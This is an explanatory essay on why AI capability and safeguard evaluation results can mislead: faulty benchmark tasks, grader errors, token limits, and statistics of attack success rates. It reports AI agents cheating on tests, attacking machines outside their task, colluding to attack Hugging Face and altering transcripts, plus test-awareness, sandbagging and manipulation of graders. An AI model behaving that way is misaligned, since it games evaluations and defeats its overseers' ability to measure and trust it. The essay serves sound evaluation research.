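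OpenAI did revise the benchmark. At launch, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 72.2% in exploit mode and GPT-5 scored 31.9%, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI and Paradigm launch EVMbench smart contract benchmark*. By July, OpenAI's post gave 117 vulnerabilities instead of 120, and scores of 71.0% and 33.3%, without noting the change. Removing just one of the 24 vulnerabilities in exploit mode would produce the new scores, if GPT-5.3-Codex had fully exploited it and GPT-5 had not. Such a vulnerability is unlikely to be one of the four that OpenZeppelin calls impossible, since a model exploited it. The other two deletions might be, but OpenAI has not said which vulnerabilities it removed or why, so the revision is poor evidence that it accepted the audit.

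OpenZeppelin says four wrong answers are enough to change any tool's score and reorder a leaderboard. They account for at most 3.3 percentage points of a detect score, which can change the order in the middle of the table. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) retested the models and found several models or settings only one or two vulnerabilities apart. The leader, Claude Opus 4.6, was 12 vulnerabilities ahead of the next, so four wrong answers could not have moved it out of first place.

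The four findings are also weak evidence about the rest of the benchmark. OpenZeppelin looked only at audits from after August 2025, and Peng and colleagues count about 36 of the 40 code repositories as older than that. All four findings concern code for Tempo, a payments blockchain, and came from Tempo's own auditing process rather than the public contests that supplied most of EVMbench. They therefore don't directly support OpenZeppelin's conclusion that contest findings need expert review before they go into a benchmark, though this is probably good advice.

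### Whether the models had seen the answers

OpenZeppelin chose the newer audits because it suspected contamination in the older ones. EVMbench cuts off web access during the test, but most of its vulnerabilities come from public reports from 2024 and 2025, and OpenZeppelin puts the training cutoffs of the best models between May and August 2025. Those models were therefore probably trained on many of the reports. EVMbench includes a marker string so that future developers can filter it out of their training data, but this doesn't help with reports that models have already been trained on.

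This argument is based on dates, and OpenZeppelin did not test whether any model remembered an answer. Peng and colleagues, one of whom works for BlockSec, another blockchain security company, assembled 22 real attacks that took place after every model in their study was released, so no model could have trained on them.

In detect mode, most models did better on the new attacks than on EVMbench. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 47.5% to 65.0% and GLM-5 from 20.8% to 42.9%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro with custom tools fell from 37.5% to 30.0%. The gains suggest that most models didn't rely heavily on memory, because models that did would be expected to do worse on new cases. But the new cases may be easier, since each contains a single vulnerability that a real attacker had already used.

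In exploit mode, the best model had scored 61.1% on EVMbench, but none of the five models that attempted the 22 new attacks succeeded at any. Peng and colleagues argue that this directly contradicts EVMbench's claim that finding a vulnerability is harder than exploiting it. However, the new test was stricter, because the models got no hints and had to reconstruct the attack from a copy of the real blockchain within six hours. The drop in scores therefore doesn't isolate the effect of memory. The test also covered only models available in March 2026.

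A score of zero everywhere should also make an evaluator suspect the tasks. Peng and colleagues partly address this concern, because they used only attacks that real attackers had carried out and that they could reproduce in isolation. They also saw the models spend most of their time reading code without settling on a plan, which looks more like a lack of skill than a broken environment.

### Why careful reviewers still miss broken tasks

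The best evidence of how common broken tasks can be comes from ordinary programming. In SWE-bench, a model tries to fix bugs that were reported and later resolved in open-source projects, and hidden tests grade its fixes. The original version had many faulty tasks, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of its tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

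OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that faults remained. In an audit of 138 tasks, at least six engineers independently reviewed each task, and at least 59.4% of the tasks had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the description did not mention. One set of tests, for example, imported a function by a name that appeared nowhere in the task, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra functionality that nobody had asked for. For example, one task's tests covered three bugs, although its description covered only one.

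The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which were those its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. Models will usually fail a task if its tests reject correct solutions, so broken tasks are overrepresented among the failed ones. The audit found about 82 broken tasks, which is 16% of the full 500. That is a minimum, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. Their tests can't reject every correct solution, since o3 passed them regularly, but they may accept wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models passed 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without a correct fix, and an audit of only failed tasks will not find such errors.

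Contamination made the faults worse. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning included information from the software's release notes about an unstated requirement. OpenAI then used another model to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, and all three reproduced parts of the original fixes or descriptions word for word. A model that has seen the answers can pass a broken task that an equally skilled model that hasn't seen them would fail. OpenAI published this test five days after it released EVMbench, and nobody appears to have run it on EVMbench.

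The audit also shows the limits of the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Seven months earlier, Zhu and colleagues had used it to give SWE-bench Verified full marks for its tasks, including the check that each one is solvable, on the grounds that a real fix existed for every bug. But a real fix shows only that the tests accept one correct answer, not that they accept all of them. Cybench's clean result also deserves some caution, because several of its marks rest on what its own paper says about verification.

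OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, then retracted the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, or 27.4% of the public set, and human engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken, but this doesn't count any broken tasks that the filter missed.

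An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, puts the share of unsolvable tasks lower, at 15% to 24%. Most of the gap arises because OpenAI also counts tasks whose tests are too lenient, which a model can still solve. Without the tasks that reviewers put mainly in that category, OpenAI's two counts fall to roughly 23% and 25%.

Models nevertheless reached 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, more than expected if nearly a quarter of the tasks could not be solved honestly. Some models must have guessed the hidden requirements or had information about them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

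These percentages don't carry over to capture-the-flag tasks, whose simple graders have fewer ways to reject correct work. They are more relevant to tests in which a model repairs vulnerable code. Reviewers can miss faults in any kind of task, however. Three experts checked each task in SWE-bench Verified and still missed the faults, and an evaluator with 48 to 72 hours for a whole job is unlikely to do better.

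### Attack success rates in safeguard tests

Safeguard tests depend even more on judgment. Their usual result is an attack success rate, the share of attempts that get through. There is often no flag to look for, so evaluators have to decide whether each reply was harmful. When there are thousands of replies, they often use another AI model to make that decision.

Model graders can be quite accurate when they have a clear answer to compare with. EVMbench uses GPT-5 to decide whether a model's report describes a vulnerability on the answer key. Peng and colleagues tested GPT-5 on altered reports, and it accepted all 120 that were still correct and 3 of the 120 that were not. Two newer models wrongly accepted only one. But GPT-5 had written the altered reports from the answer key, and real reports are probably messier. The test also measures only agreement with the key, so even a perfect grader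 would award points for vulnerabilities that are on the key but don't exist.

An error rate that hardly matters in a capability test can invalidate a safeguard test. GPT-5's 3 mistakes in 120 come to 2.5%, which makes little difference to a detect score of 40%. But if a safeguard stops all of 1,000 attacks and the grader mistakes 2.5% of the harmless replies for harmful ones, the evaluator will report 25 successful attacks when there were none. Graders can also miss real failures. For example, a grader that looks for refusals will mark a reply as safe if it opens with an apology and then supplies the malicious code.

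Graders can also be manipulated. Peng and colleagues began 120 incorrect reports with a sentence claiming that the report matched the key, and GPT-5 accepted 4 of them. This matters more in a safeguard test, where the tester is trying to manipulate a model and the grader may read the manipulative text along with the model's reply. Zhu and colleagues ask benchmark developers to show that a model grader is accurate, consistent with itself, in agreement with humans and resistant to such inputs. The grader for WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, had not been validated and accepted empty replies as correct on some tasks.

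Even a perfect grader needs a more precise definition of harm than "the model gave harmful help". Suppose a tester asks for malware 100 times. The model refuses 60 times, gives a textbook description of how such malware works 25 times, writes code that doesn't run 10 times and writes working code 5 times. The attack success rate is 40% if anything short of a refusal counts, 15% if any code counts and 5% if only working code counts. All three definitions are defensible, but a developer deciding on a release needs to know which one the evaluator used. The relevant figure may be 15% if the attacker can repair broken code, and is probably 5% if the attacker is a novice.

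The number of attempts can create a gap just as large. If a safeguard stops 95% of individual attacks, a tester who makes ten independent attempts at each request will get through at least once on about 40% of requests. Without either making a mistake, one evaluator might report a 5% attack success rate from single attempts and another might report 40% from ten attempts per request.

Rates from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same requests, number of attempts, definition of harm and grader. If the evaluators kept their transcripts, they can regrade both sets with one definition and one grader. But if the requests differed, someone has to rerun at least one of the tests.

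## Results that do not reflect the ability or safeguard tested

A score can fail to reflect the ability or safeguard tested even when the task is solvable and the grader is accurate. The evaluator may have tested an older version of the model, or stopped it before it could finish. The model may have found the flag without using the skill under test, or behaved differently because it detected that it was being tested.

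### The wrong version or safeguards

Outside testers often begin before the developer has finished the model. OpenAI gave the outside assessors of its o3 model both early checkpoints (snapshots saved during training) and final launch candidates, according to its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). The commentator thezvi complained in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that OpenAI's published safety tests of an earlier model, o1, were largely not run on the model that customers received.

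Evaluators who tested a different version of a model can repeat the test on the released version. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the checkpoints differed slightly from the released model, so SecureBio planned to rerun its tests and report any differences. Even a slight difference can affect a result, and only the rerun can show whether it did.

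Even the same model can score differently in another product. OpenAI usually treats GPT-5.5's safety results as a good guide to those of GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model run with extra parallel computation. But on one test of practical biology knowledge, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 81.67%, just above the experts' 80%, while GPT-5.5 scored below the experts. OpenAI tested both versions in that case, but if it had relied on GPT-5.5's result alone, it would have wrongly concluded that GPT-5.5 Pro also scored below the experts.

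The same system card describes a safeguard test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a single method of attack that works on many requests. They used it to get prohibited content for every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but "a configuration issue in the version provided" kept AISI from verifying that the final configuration worked. OpenAI does not say what the issue was.

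AISI's result therefore applies to safeguards that OpenAI has since changed, and the system card contains no AISI result for the released version. OpenAI also says that the final configuration blocked all the verified high-severity attacks from other outside testers' campaigns. Blocking known attacks is weaker evidence than withstanding a new attempt, because an expert with another six hours might find a different method. Since OpenAI disclosed the gap, it is a limitation of the test rather than an error.

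Such mix-ups are easy to make because one developer may supply many configurations. For AISI's work on biological misuse, OpenAI provided prototypes of its safeguard systems and models with certain guardrails removed, and switched off individual protections during testing. An evaluator who mislabels one of these runs will credit the result to the wrong protection. AISI runs its cyber capability tests with the developers' classifiers off, so the success rates don't show how often an ordinary customer would get the same help.

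### Refusals, crashes and token limits

A model that solves 50 of 100 tasks, fails 30 and refuses 20 has a success rate of 50% if refusals count as failures, 62.5% if the evaluator leaves them out and 70% if they count as successes. For one of its biology tests, OpenAI reports one rate that counts refusals as failures and another that counts them as successes, to avoid underestimating the model. Leaving refusals out assumes that the model would have done equally well on the tasks it refused. That could be wrong, because those may be the most dangerous tasks in the set, and possibly the hardest.

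When a model refuses a request, getting an answer is better than guessing what it would have been. After GPT-5.5 refused requests from experts at CAISI, the American government's evaluator, they switched to a version trained or adjusted to refuse less. Its answers can stand in for the missing ones if the two versions are equally skilled. A high refusal rate limited what SecureBio could conclude from one of its biology tests.

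Technical failures can also look like inability. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that tests of agents depend on many pieces of software, so bugs can occur in many places. Crashes and service errors affect long tasks most. If the connection to the model has a 2% chance of failing in any hour, nearly all one-hour runs will finish, but about a third of 20-hour runs will be cut short. An evaluator who counts these interrupted runs as failures by the model will conclude that it is bad at long attacks.

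Evaluators limit tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, to control costs, and these limits also affect long tasks most. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, recent models benefited from token limits 10 to 50 times higher than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so the lower limit would have produced false failures on those tasks.

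The limit even affects how fast models seem to improve. AISI tracks improvement with time horizons, which express a model's ability as a length of task. The evaluator works out how long a skilled person needs for each task, fits a curve to the model's success rate at different lengths, and finds the length at which the model succeeds a fixed share of the time. A two-hour horizon refers to two hours of human work, not two hours of the model's running time, as eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains.

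AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures time horizons at an 80% success rate. The best models had a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. For models released over the past year, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper with the larger budget, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. A low token limit therefore hides part of the difference between older and newer models.

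AISI sometimes sets the low limit on purpose, because it keeps models comparable and because without it, models solve so many of the tasks that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The low limit is useful for tracking a trend but is a poor basis for ruling out a dangerous ability. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which could take it past a threshold for extra safeguards. AISI's runs at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, which would deter few attackers.

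Even a higher token limit can be too low. GPT-5.5 completed one of AISI's cyber ranges, a 32-step attack on a corporate network, in one of ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens, and AISI found that performance was still rising at that limit. The model may therefore succeed more often with a larger budget. More tokens don't always help. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model's scores levelled off within its usual budget. Readers can interpret a failure much better if the evaluator reports the token limit and whether scores had levelled off before it.

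### Unintended routes to a correct answer

AISI calls it cheating when a model goes outside the scope of a task or breaks its rules to reach the goal, whether or not the model intends to deceive anyone. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat in cyber tests without being prompted. Claude Mythos Preview tried in 7.8% of runs, the lowest rate, and GPT-5.4 in 14.1%, the highest, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that were not the target, or probed the test software for the answer.

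A cheating attempt only affects the score if it succeeds and the evaluator misses it. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated them. It can't be certain, because reviewers may have missed some cases. The cheating rates come from an AI monitor that reads the transcripts, and AISI treats them as minimums. Asking the models is also unreliable, because they described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning.

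Impossible tasks can make cheating worse. AISI once accidentally made a task impossible to solve by misconfiguring it, and the model persisted to the point of running code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own test systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. A grader would have recorded only that the run failed.

### METR's three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

How an evaluator treats cheating can matter more than anything else in the analysis. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the tasks as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. These were software tasks, not security tasks, but security tests also face the problem of cheating.

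METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR then calculated the horizon under three rules:

| Rule for cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | How long a task does the model complete within the rules? |
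| Discard them | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | How well does the model do in the runs where it doesn't cheat? |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given | How long a task can the model pass by any means? |

For example, suppose a model makes ten attempts at a task that takes a person 20 hours. It solves the task without cheating in two attempts, fails without cheating in three and passes by cheating in five. The same ten attempts give a success rate of 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the evaluator discards the cheating attempts and 70% if cheating counts as success. Only the last figure is above the 50% that defines the horizon.

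METR's standard rule suits someone who wants to know how much work the model will complete properly, but it can understate ability, because a model that cheats at a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success seems to suit a security test, since a real attacker doesn't care about rules, but the 270 hours then partly measure how easy METR's test was to exploit. Some of the shortcuts relied on flaws in the test, such as hidden source code with the expected answer to a coding task, which a real company's network doesn't contain.

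Discarding the cheating runs leaves a sample that is not random. If a model cheats mostly when a task is too hard for it, discarding those runs removes the tasks it would have failed. In METR's case, it left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative for measuring a long time horizon.

METR considered none of the three figures robust, because the result depended so heavily on which runs it identified as cheating and how it treated them. The highest figure is far above the range METR's tasks can measure reliably. The interval around the 71-hour figure extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, and even for the lowest figure, the upper end of the interval is eight times the lower end.

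METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but it relies partly on the developer's own measurements, and an outside test should reduce the need for that.

GPT-5.6 Sol stood out less in AISI's cyber tests, where it attempted to cheat in 12.6% of runs, less often than GPT-5.4. The two evaluators used different tasks and somewhat different definitions, and METR believes that prompts and exact task wording can also affect the rate. An evaluator therefore can't use a cheating rate from one test to correct the scores from another.

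### Scores from the test behind the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI ran ExploitGym, the set of tasks built on real software flaws, with tens of thousands of agents. Each agent was a copy of a model with its own task, and OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. About 1,200 began exchanging messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

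OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, study the agents' messages and transcripts. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face more to learn how the grader worked than to steal answers. Many agents had tasks that ExploitGym's developers had unintentionally made impossible, because the flaw the agents had to use did not allow the attack. These agents could not succeed honestly, so they looked for another way to pass.

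Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce correct flags without attacking their targets. They were reluctant to submit these flags because they expected the grader to read their transcripts and reject flags obtained this way. METR believes OpenAI never set up this check, so the flags would have passed.

A correct flag from these runs is therefore weak evidence that the model exploited the flaw. The agents' mistaken belief in a stricter grader probably prevented many false successes, but METR's investigation does not show how many because it examined behaviour, not scores. There were probably also false failures, since some agents agreed to experiments that risked their own tasks so that others could learn about the grader, and several crashed or ended their runs this way.

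Communication between the agents is a problem even when they succeed without cheating. A benchmark score normally describes what one agent can do alone, but these agents shared findings and sometimes worked on the same task in teams. The usual statistics also assume that runs are independent. If one agent's discovery helps fifty others succeed, those fifty successes provide much less evidence than fifty independent ones would.

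Rereading the transcripts would only partly solve this. The agents had altered about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts in METR's collection, so those transcripts did not match what had happened. The alterations METR noticed were small tests, but it could not rule out larger ones that were harder to detect.

These doubts don't extend to every ExploitGym score. An evaluator who kept the agents apart and checked how each one got its flag would avoid most of them, although the impossible tasks would still lower the maximum score. Two ExploitGym scores are hard to compare if one evaluator checked the method and the other checked only the flag. OpenAI (2026) described the unreleased model in the attack as a research prototype that it never intended to release, so that model's scores had little bearing on a product, but the July runs also included GPT-5.6 Sol.

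### Models that recognise a test

Models increasingly write that they may be in a test. According to OpenAI, Apollo Research found moderate or stronger signs of this in 22.1% of its samples from GPT-5.5, 17.3% from GPT-5.4 and 11.7% from GPT-5.3-Codex, all pre-release versions. These tests measured alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. METR also observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment.

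The environment can reveal to a model that it is being tested, even if the prompt doesn't. In an experiment that AISI described in April 2026, an open-source agent called OpenClaw explored the isolated machine it was running on. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

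A model's awareness that it is being tested matters little when it succeeds at a capture-the-flag task. The prompt often makes clear that the task is an exercise, and knowing this doesn't help a model break into a machine. If the transcript shows a working attack by the intended route, the model has the ability.

Failures are harder to interpret, because a model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research's evidence on GPT-5.5 is fairly reassuring, but it is weak evidence about what the model would do in a security test that it did not recognise as a check on its honesty. GPT-5.5 scored 99.6% in a test that gave it an incentive to score below 50%. It showed signs of recognising an alignment test in 52% of the samples with that incentive and in none of the samples without it. The model apparently recognised the test because of the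 incentive, so it may have answered honestly because it suspected that somebody was checking.

Safeguard tests are more vulnerable because they are meant to predict how a model will treat a real abuser. A model that recognises the tester might refuse more often than it would in ordinary use, or it might help more readily because it treats the request as a harmless exercise, much as models in Irregular's tests treated real companies as simulated ones. Separate misuse classifiers don't depend on how the model interprets the request, so the uncertainty mainly concerns the model's own refusals.

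How often a model mentions a test is also a poor guide to how much its behaviour changes, because it can recognise a test without writing so, or mention one and behave no differently. Evaluators can measure the effect by adding or removing clues that the model is being tested and comparing its behaviour, as Anthropic did with its transcripts from Irregular's tests. The rise from 11.7% to 22.1% is a good reason to make that comparison before relying on a refusal rate, though it does not mean that twice as many results are wrong.

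## How one error changes scores, comparisons and decisions

How much an evaluation error changes a result depends on how many tasks or runs it affects, how the grader scored them, and what conclusion the result is used to support. Some errors move a score by several points without affecting any decision, while a smaller error can change a decision from "no" to "yes".

### Five faulty tasks out of fifty

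Suppose an evaluator gives a model 50 tasks, with one run each, and later learns that five of the tasks are faulty. The model solved 27 of the 45 sound tasks, or 60%. If the five faulty tasks are impossible, the reported score is 27 out of 50, or 54%. If they leak their answers and the model uses them, the reported score is 32 out of 50, or 64%.

On a fully working suite, the model would have scored between 54% and 64%, depending on how many of the five broken tasks it solved. If the developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that reaches 60%, the evaluator can't tell whether this model requires them without repairing and rerunning those tasks. The model would need to solve at least three of the five to reach 60%.

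A shortcut is to drop the five faulty tasks and report the 60% score on the rest. This works if the faulty tasks are otherwise like the sound ones. If the model had a 60% chance at each, it would solve at least three of the five about 68% of the time. But faults may be more common in some kinds of task. A simulated network of twenty machines has more parts that can break than a single server, and it is usually harder to attack. If the five faulty tasks are the hardest in the suite, 60% is too high an estimate for the whole suite.

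*HLE-Verified* (2026) warns that flawed questions distort scores most when they aren't randomly distributed. The paper describes a corrected version of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 difficult questions. The corrections raised eight models' scores by 7 to 10 points on average, and by 30 to 40 points on the questions with errors in the problem or the answer.

The arithmetic of the example applies to any suite. Let b be the share of faulty tasks, p the rate at which the model solves sound tasks, and s the rate at which faulty tasks score as solved. Then:

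**observed score = (1 − b)p + bs**

In the example, b is 0.1 and p is 0.6, so the score is 0.54 when s is 0 and 0.64 when s is 1. The observed score differs from p by b(s − p). Impossible tasks (s = 0) therefore lower a strong model's score more than a weak one's. With b at 0.1, a model that solves 90% of the sound tasks loses 9 points and a model that solves 20% loses 2. Leaked answers (s = 1) raise the weak model's score by 8 points and the strong model's by 1. If s equals p, the score doesn't change, so a plausible score is poor evidence that the tasks work.

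*UniCode* (2025), a paper on a benchmark of machine-generated programming problems, gives the same formula and rearranges it to recover the solve rate on sound tasks:

**p = (observed score − bs) / (1 − b)**

A reader who knows that the score is 54% and that 10% of the tasks were faulty, but not how they were faulty, can try s = 0 and s = 1 and find that p is between 49% and 60%. If b is also uncertain, using its largest plausible value at both ends gives the widest range. *UniCode* mistakenly uses the smallest value for the upper end. If the reader knew only that between 0% and 10% of the tasks were faulty, the paper's formula would put the upper limit at 54% and exclude the true value of 60%.

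The paper also suggests estimating the highest plausible s by running a trivial program on the tasks. This will catch a grader that accepts empty answers but miss a flag left in a log file, which a capable model may find.

These ranges cover only the score on the 50 tasks. If the developer's threshold is meant to apply to the model's general ability at this kind of task, the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than the fault does. Solving 27 of 45 tasks is consistent with a true rate of about 46% to 73%, so the result would have been undecided even if all 50 tasks had worked.

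### Comparing two models

Suppose the model in the example is Model A, and Model B solves 18 of the 45 sound tasks, or 40%. After the repair, A solves three of the other five tasks and B solves two, so each model's solve rate on all 50 tasks equals its rate on the 45.

| State of the five tasks | Model A | Model B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired for both models | 60% | 40% | 20 |
| Impossible for both | 54% | 36% | 18 |
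| Answers leak to both | 64% | 46% | 18 |
| Impossible for A, repaired before B's test | 54% | 40% | 14 |
| Answers leak to A, repaired before B's test | 64% | 40% | 24 |
| Answers leak, but only A uses them | 64% | 40% | 24 |

When a fault affects both models equally, the gap shrinks by the share of faulty tasks, here from 20 points to 18. The comparison stays fairly accurate even though both scores are wrong. If the evaluator repairs the suite and tests only Model B, B's score becomes correct but the comparison gets worse. This mistake is easy to make because reusing an older model's score is cheaper than testing that model again.

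The last row shows that the same faulty test can produce different errors in two models' scores. This difference can reverse their ranking. If Model B had solved 26 of the 45 sound tasks and used the leaked answers, while Model A had not used them, B would have led by 62% to 60% despite solving slightly fewer of the sound tasks.

Graders can create the same problem in safeguard tests. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for the attack success rate that an evaluator should expect to observe. If a is the true rate, t the share of real successes that the grader recognises, and f the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes, then:

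**observed attack success rate = ta + f(1 − a)**

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and the grader is 80% accurate on each. The measured rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%, because the grader makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. This would happen if it recognised 76% of successes and miscounted 16% of failures as successes on the first system, but recognised 90% and miscounted 30% on the second. Equal overall accuracy is therefore not enough to make a comparison fair. They also cite earlier research in which graders often mistook a distinctive safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

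Unequal numbers of attempts can also distort a comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack method and 31% for an older one. The study's method could pick the most promising of 392 responses per request, while the older method had a single response.

### Why more runs don't remove a shared fault

Random errors tend to cancel out because some raise a score and others lower it, but a shared fault shifts every affected run in the same direction. If the evaluator in the example gives Model A ten runs at each task instead of one, the five impossible tasks produce fifty failures instead of five, and the expected score is still 54%.

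The extra runs do narrow the margin of error. With 50 runs, the usual formula for a 95% confidence interval gives 54% plus or minus 14 points, which includes the true 60%. With 500 runs, it gives 54% plus or minus 4 points, or about 50% to 58%, which excludes the true 60%.

The narrow interval would be flawed even if all the tasks worked, because its formula assumes 500 independent runs, while ten runs at the same task share that task's difficulty. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with 16 models and 99 programming problems, running each model five times on each problem under each of two prompts. On average, a model got the same result in all five runs on 80% of the problems. Intervals that treated the runs as independent were about half as wide as they should have been for predicting performance on new problems. With proper intervals,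 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard were too close to separate. Unlimited runs at each problem would have narrowed the typical model's interval by only 14%.

The standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per task and ρ measures how similar runs of the same task are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Zhou and colleagues found a typical ρ of 0.74, so a model's 495 runs under one prompt gave about as much information as 125 independent runs. These values come from short coding problems at one randomness setting. Chance can affect a long attack at more points, so ρ may well be lower in security tests. The effect can be larger in other evaluations. *evalci* (2026), a paper on statistical software for evaluations, cites earlier work in which the proper margins of error were more than three times the usual ones.

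Proper margins of error describe the uncertainty better, but they don't correct the score. An evaluator who corrects the margin but leaves in the five impossible tasks will still report 54%, with a wider margin.

Faults in a shared test environment similarly make the results of runs at different tasks depend on each other. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a target is offline. If each of 100 runs has its own target, about ten runs will fail for this reason, give or take three. If all 100 share one target, there is a 10% chance that they all fail for this reason; otherwise none do. The average number of runs that fail is the same, but an evaluator who sees only one batch from a shared target can't tell from the scores whether the target was offline.

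Testing more models doesn't necessarily help either. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied models that estimate unknown quantities. On one set of questions, averaging the models' answers did not reduce their bias, although it would have made the bias almost four times smaller if their errors had been independent. Mistakes in the answer key were not the main cause. When several models fail the same security task, the cause may be a defect in the task or something the models have in common, such as a gap in their training.

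### Claims that a model cannot do something

One genuine success proves that a model can carry out an attack, while repeated failures only limit how often it is likely to succeed. If the true success rate is p, the chance of n independent failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, approximately 3/n. After 100 runs without a success, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the model succeeds in less than 3% of such runs.

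Now suppose that in 40 of the 100 runs, the model had no connection to its target. *GreyZone* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents against attacks, points out that a timeout or failed delivery doesn't show that a system resisted. The same reasoning applies to these 40 runs. Only 60 valid runs remain, so the upper bound rises from 3% to 5%. If the connection was missing in all 100 runs, there is no bound. The evaluator could write "no successes" in each case, so readers need the number of valid runs to tell the cases apart.

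The bound also rises if the grader misses real successes. If it recognises only half of them, the bound doubles, to 6% for 100 valid runs and 10% for 60. Correlation between runs raises the bound too. If the 100 runs consist of ten runs at each of ten tasks, and the correlation between runs of the same task (ρ) is only 0.1, they give as much information as about 53 independent runs, and the bound is near 6%.

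Even a correct bound of 3% does not justify saying that an attack "cannot" succeed. If each attempt has an independent 3% chance of success, an attacker who tries 50 times has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. At 5% per attempt, that chance is 92%.

### How much a clean result proves

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) examines how much a test that finds no harmful outputs should change someone's mind about a model. Kaur, who works for the research arm of the security company APIsec, argues that safety benchmarks work well for common harms and badly for rare ones, and that an evaluator can calculate the boundary before running the test. She rejects the view that these benchmarks are close to worthless.

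The calculation compares the hypothesis that the model produces harmful output at some elevated rate with the hypothesis that it does so at an acceptable rate, which Kaur usually sets at half the elevated one. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, and the test has 520 prompts, as the widely used benchmark AdvBench does, the probability of a clean result is 0.5% at the elevated rate and 7.4% at the acceptable rate. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second, or 0.07. Someone who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely should, after a clean result, put the probability of the elevated rate at about 7%.

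If the rates are ten times lower, 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result is likely under both hypotheses. A model with a true rate of 0.1% has a 59% chance of producing no harmful output in 520 prompts. The likelihood ratio is 0.77, so the probability of the elevated rate falls only from 50% to 44%. Kaur concludes that developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks for the rarest harms and rely on other evidence.

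Kaur's central argument holds up. It needs only elementary mathematics, as she acknowledges, and its main conclusions don't depend on the exact harm rates, which she takes from published estimates. Some of her other claims are weaker.

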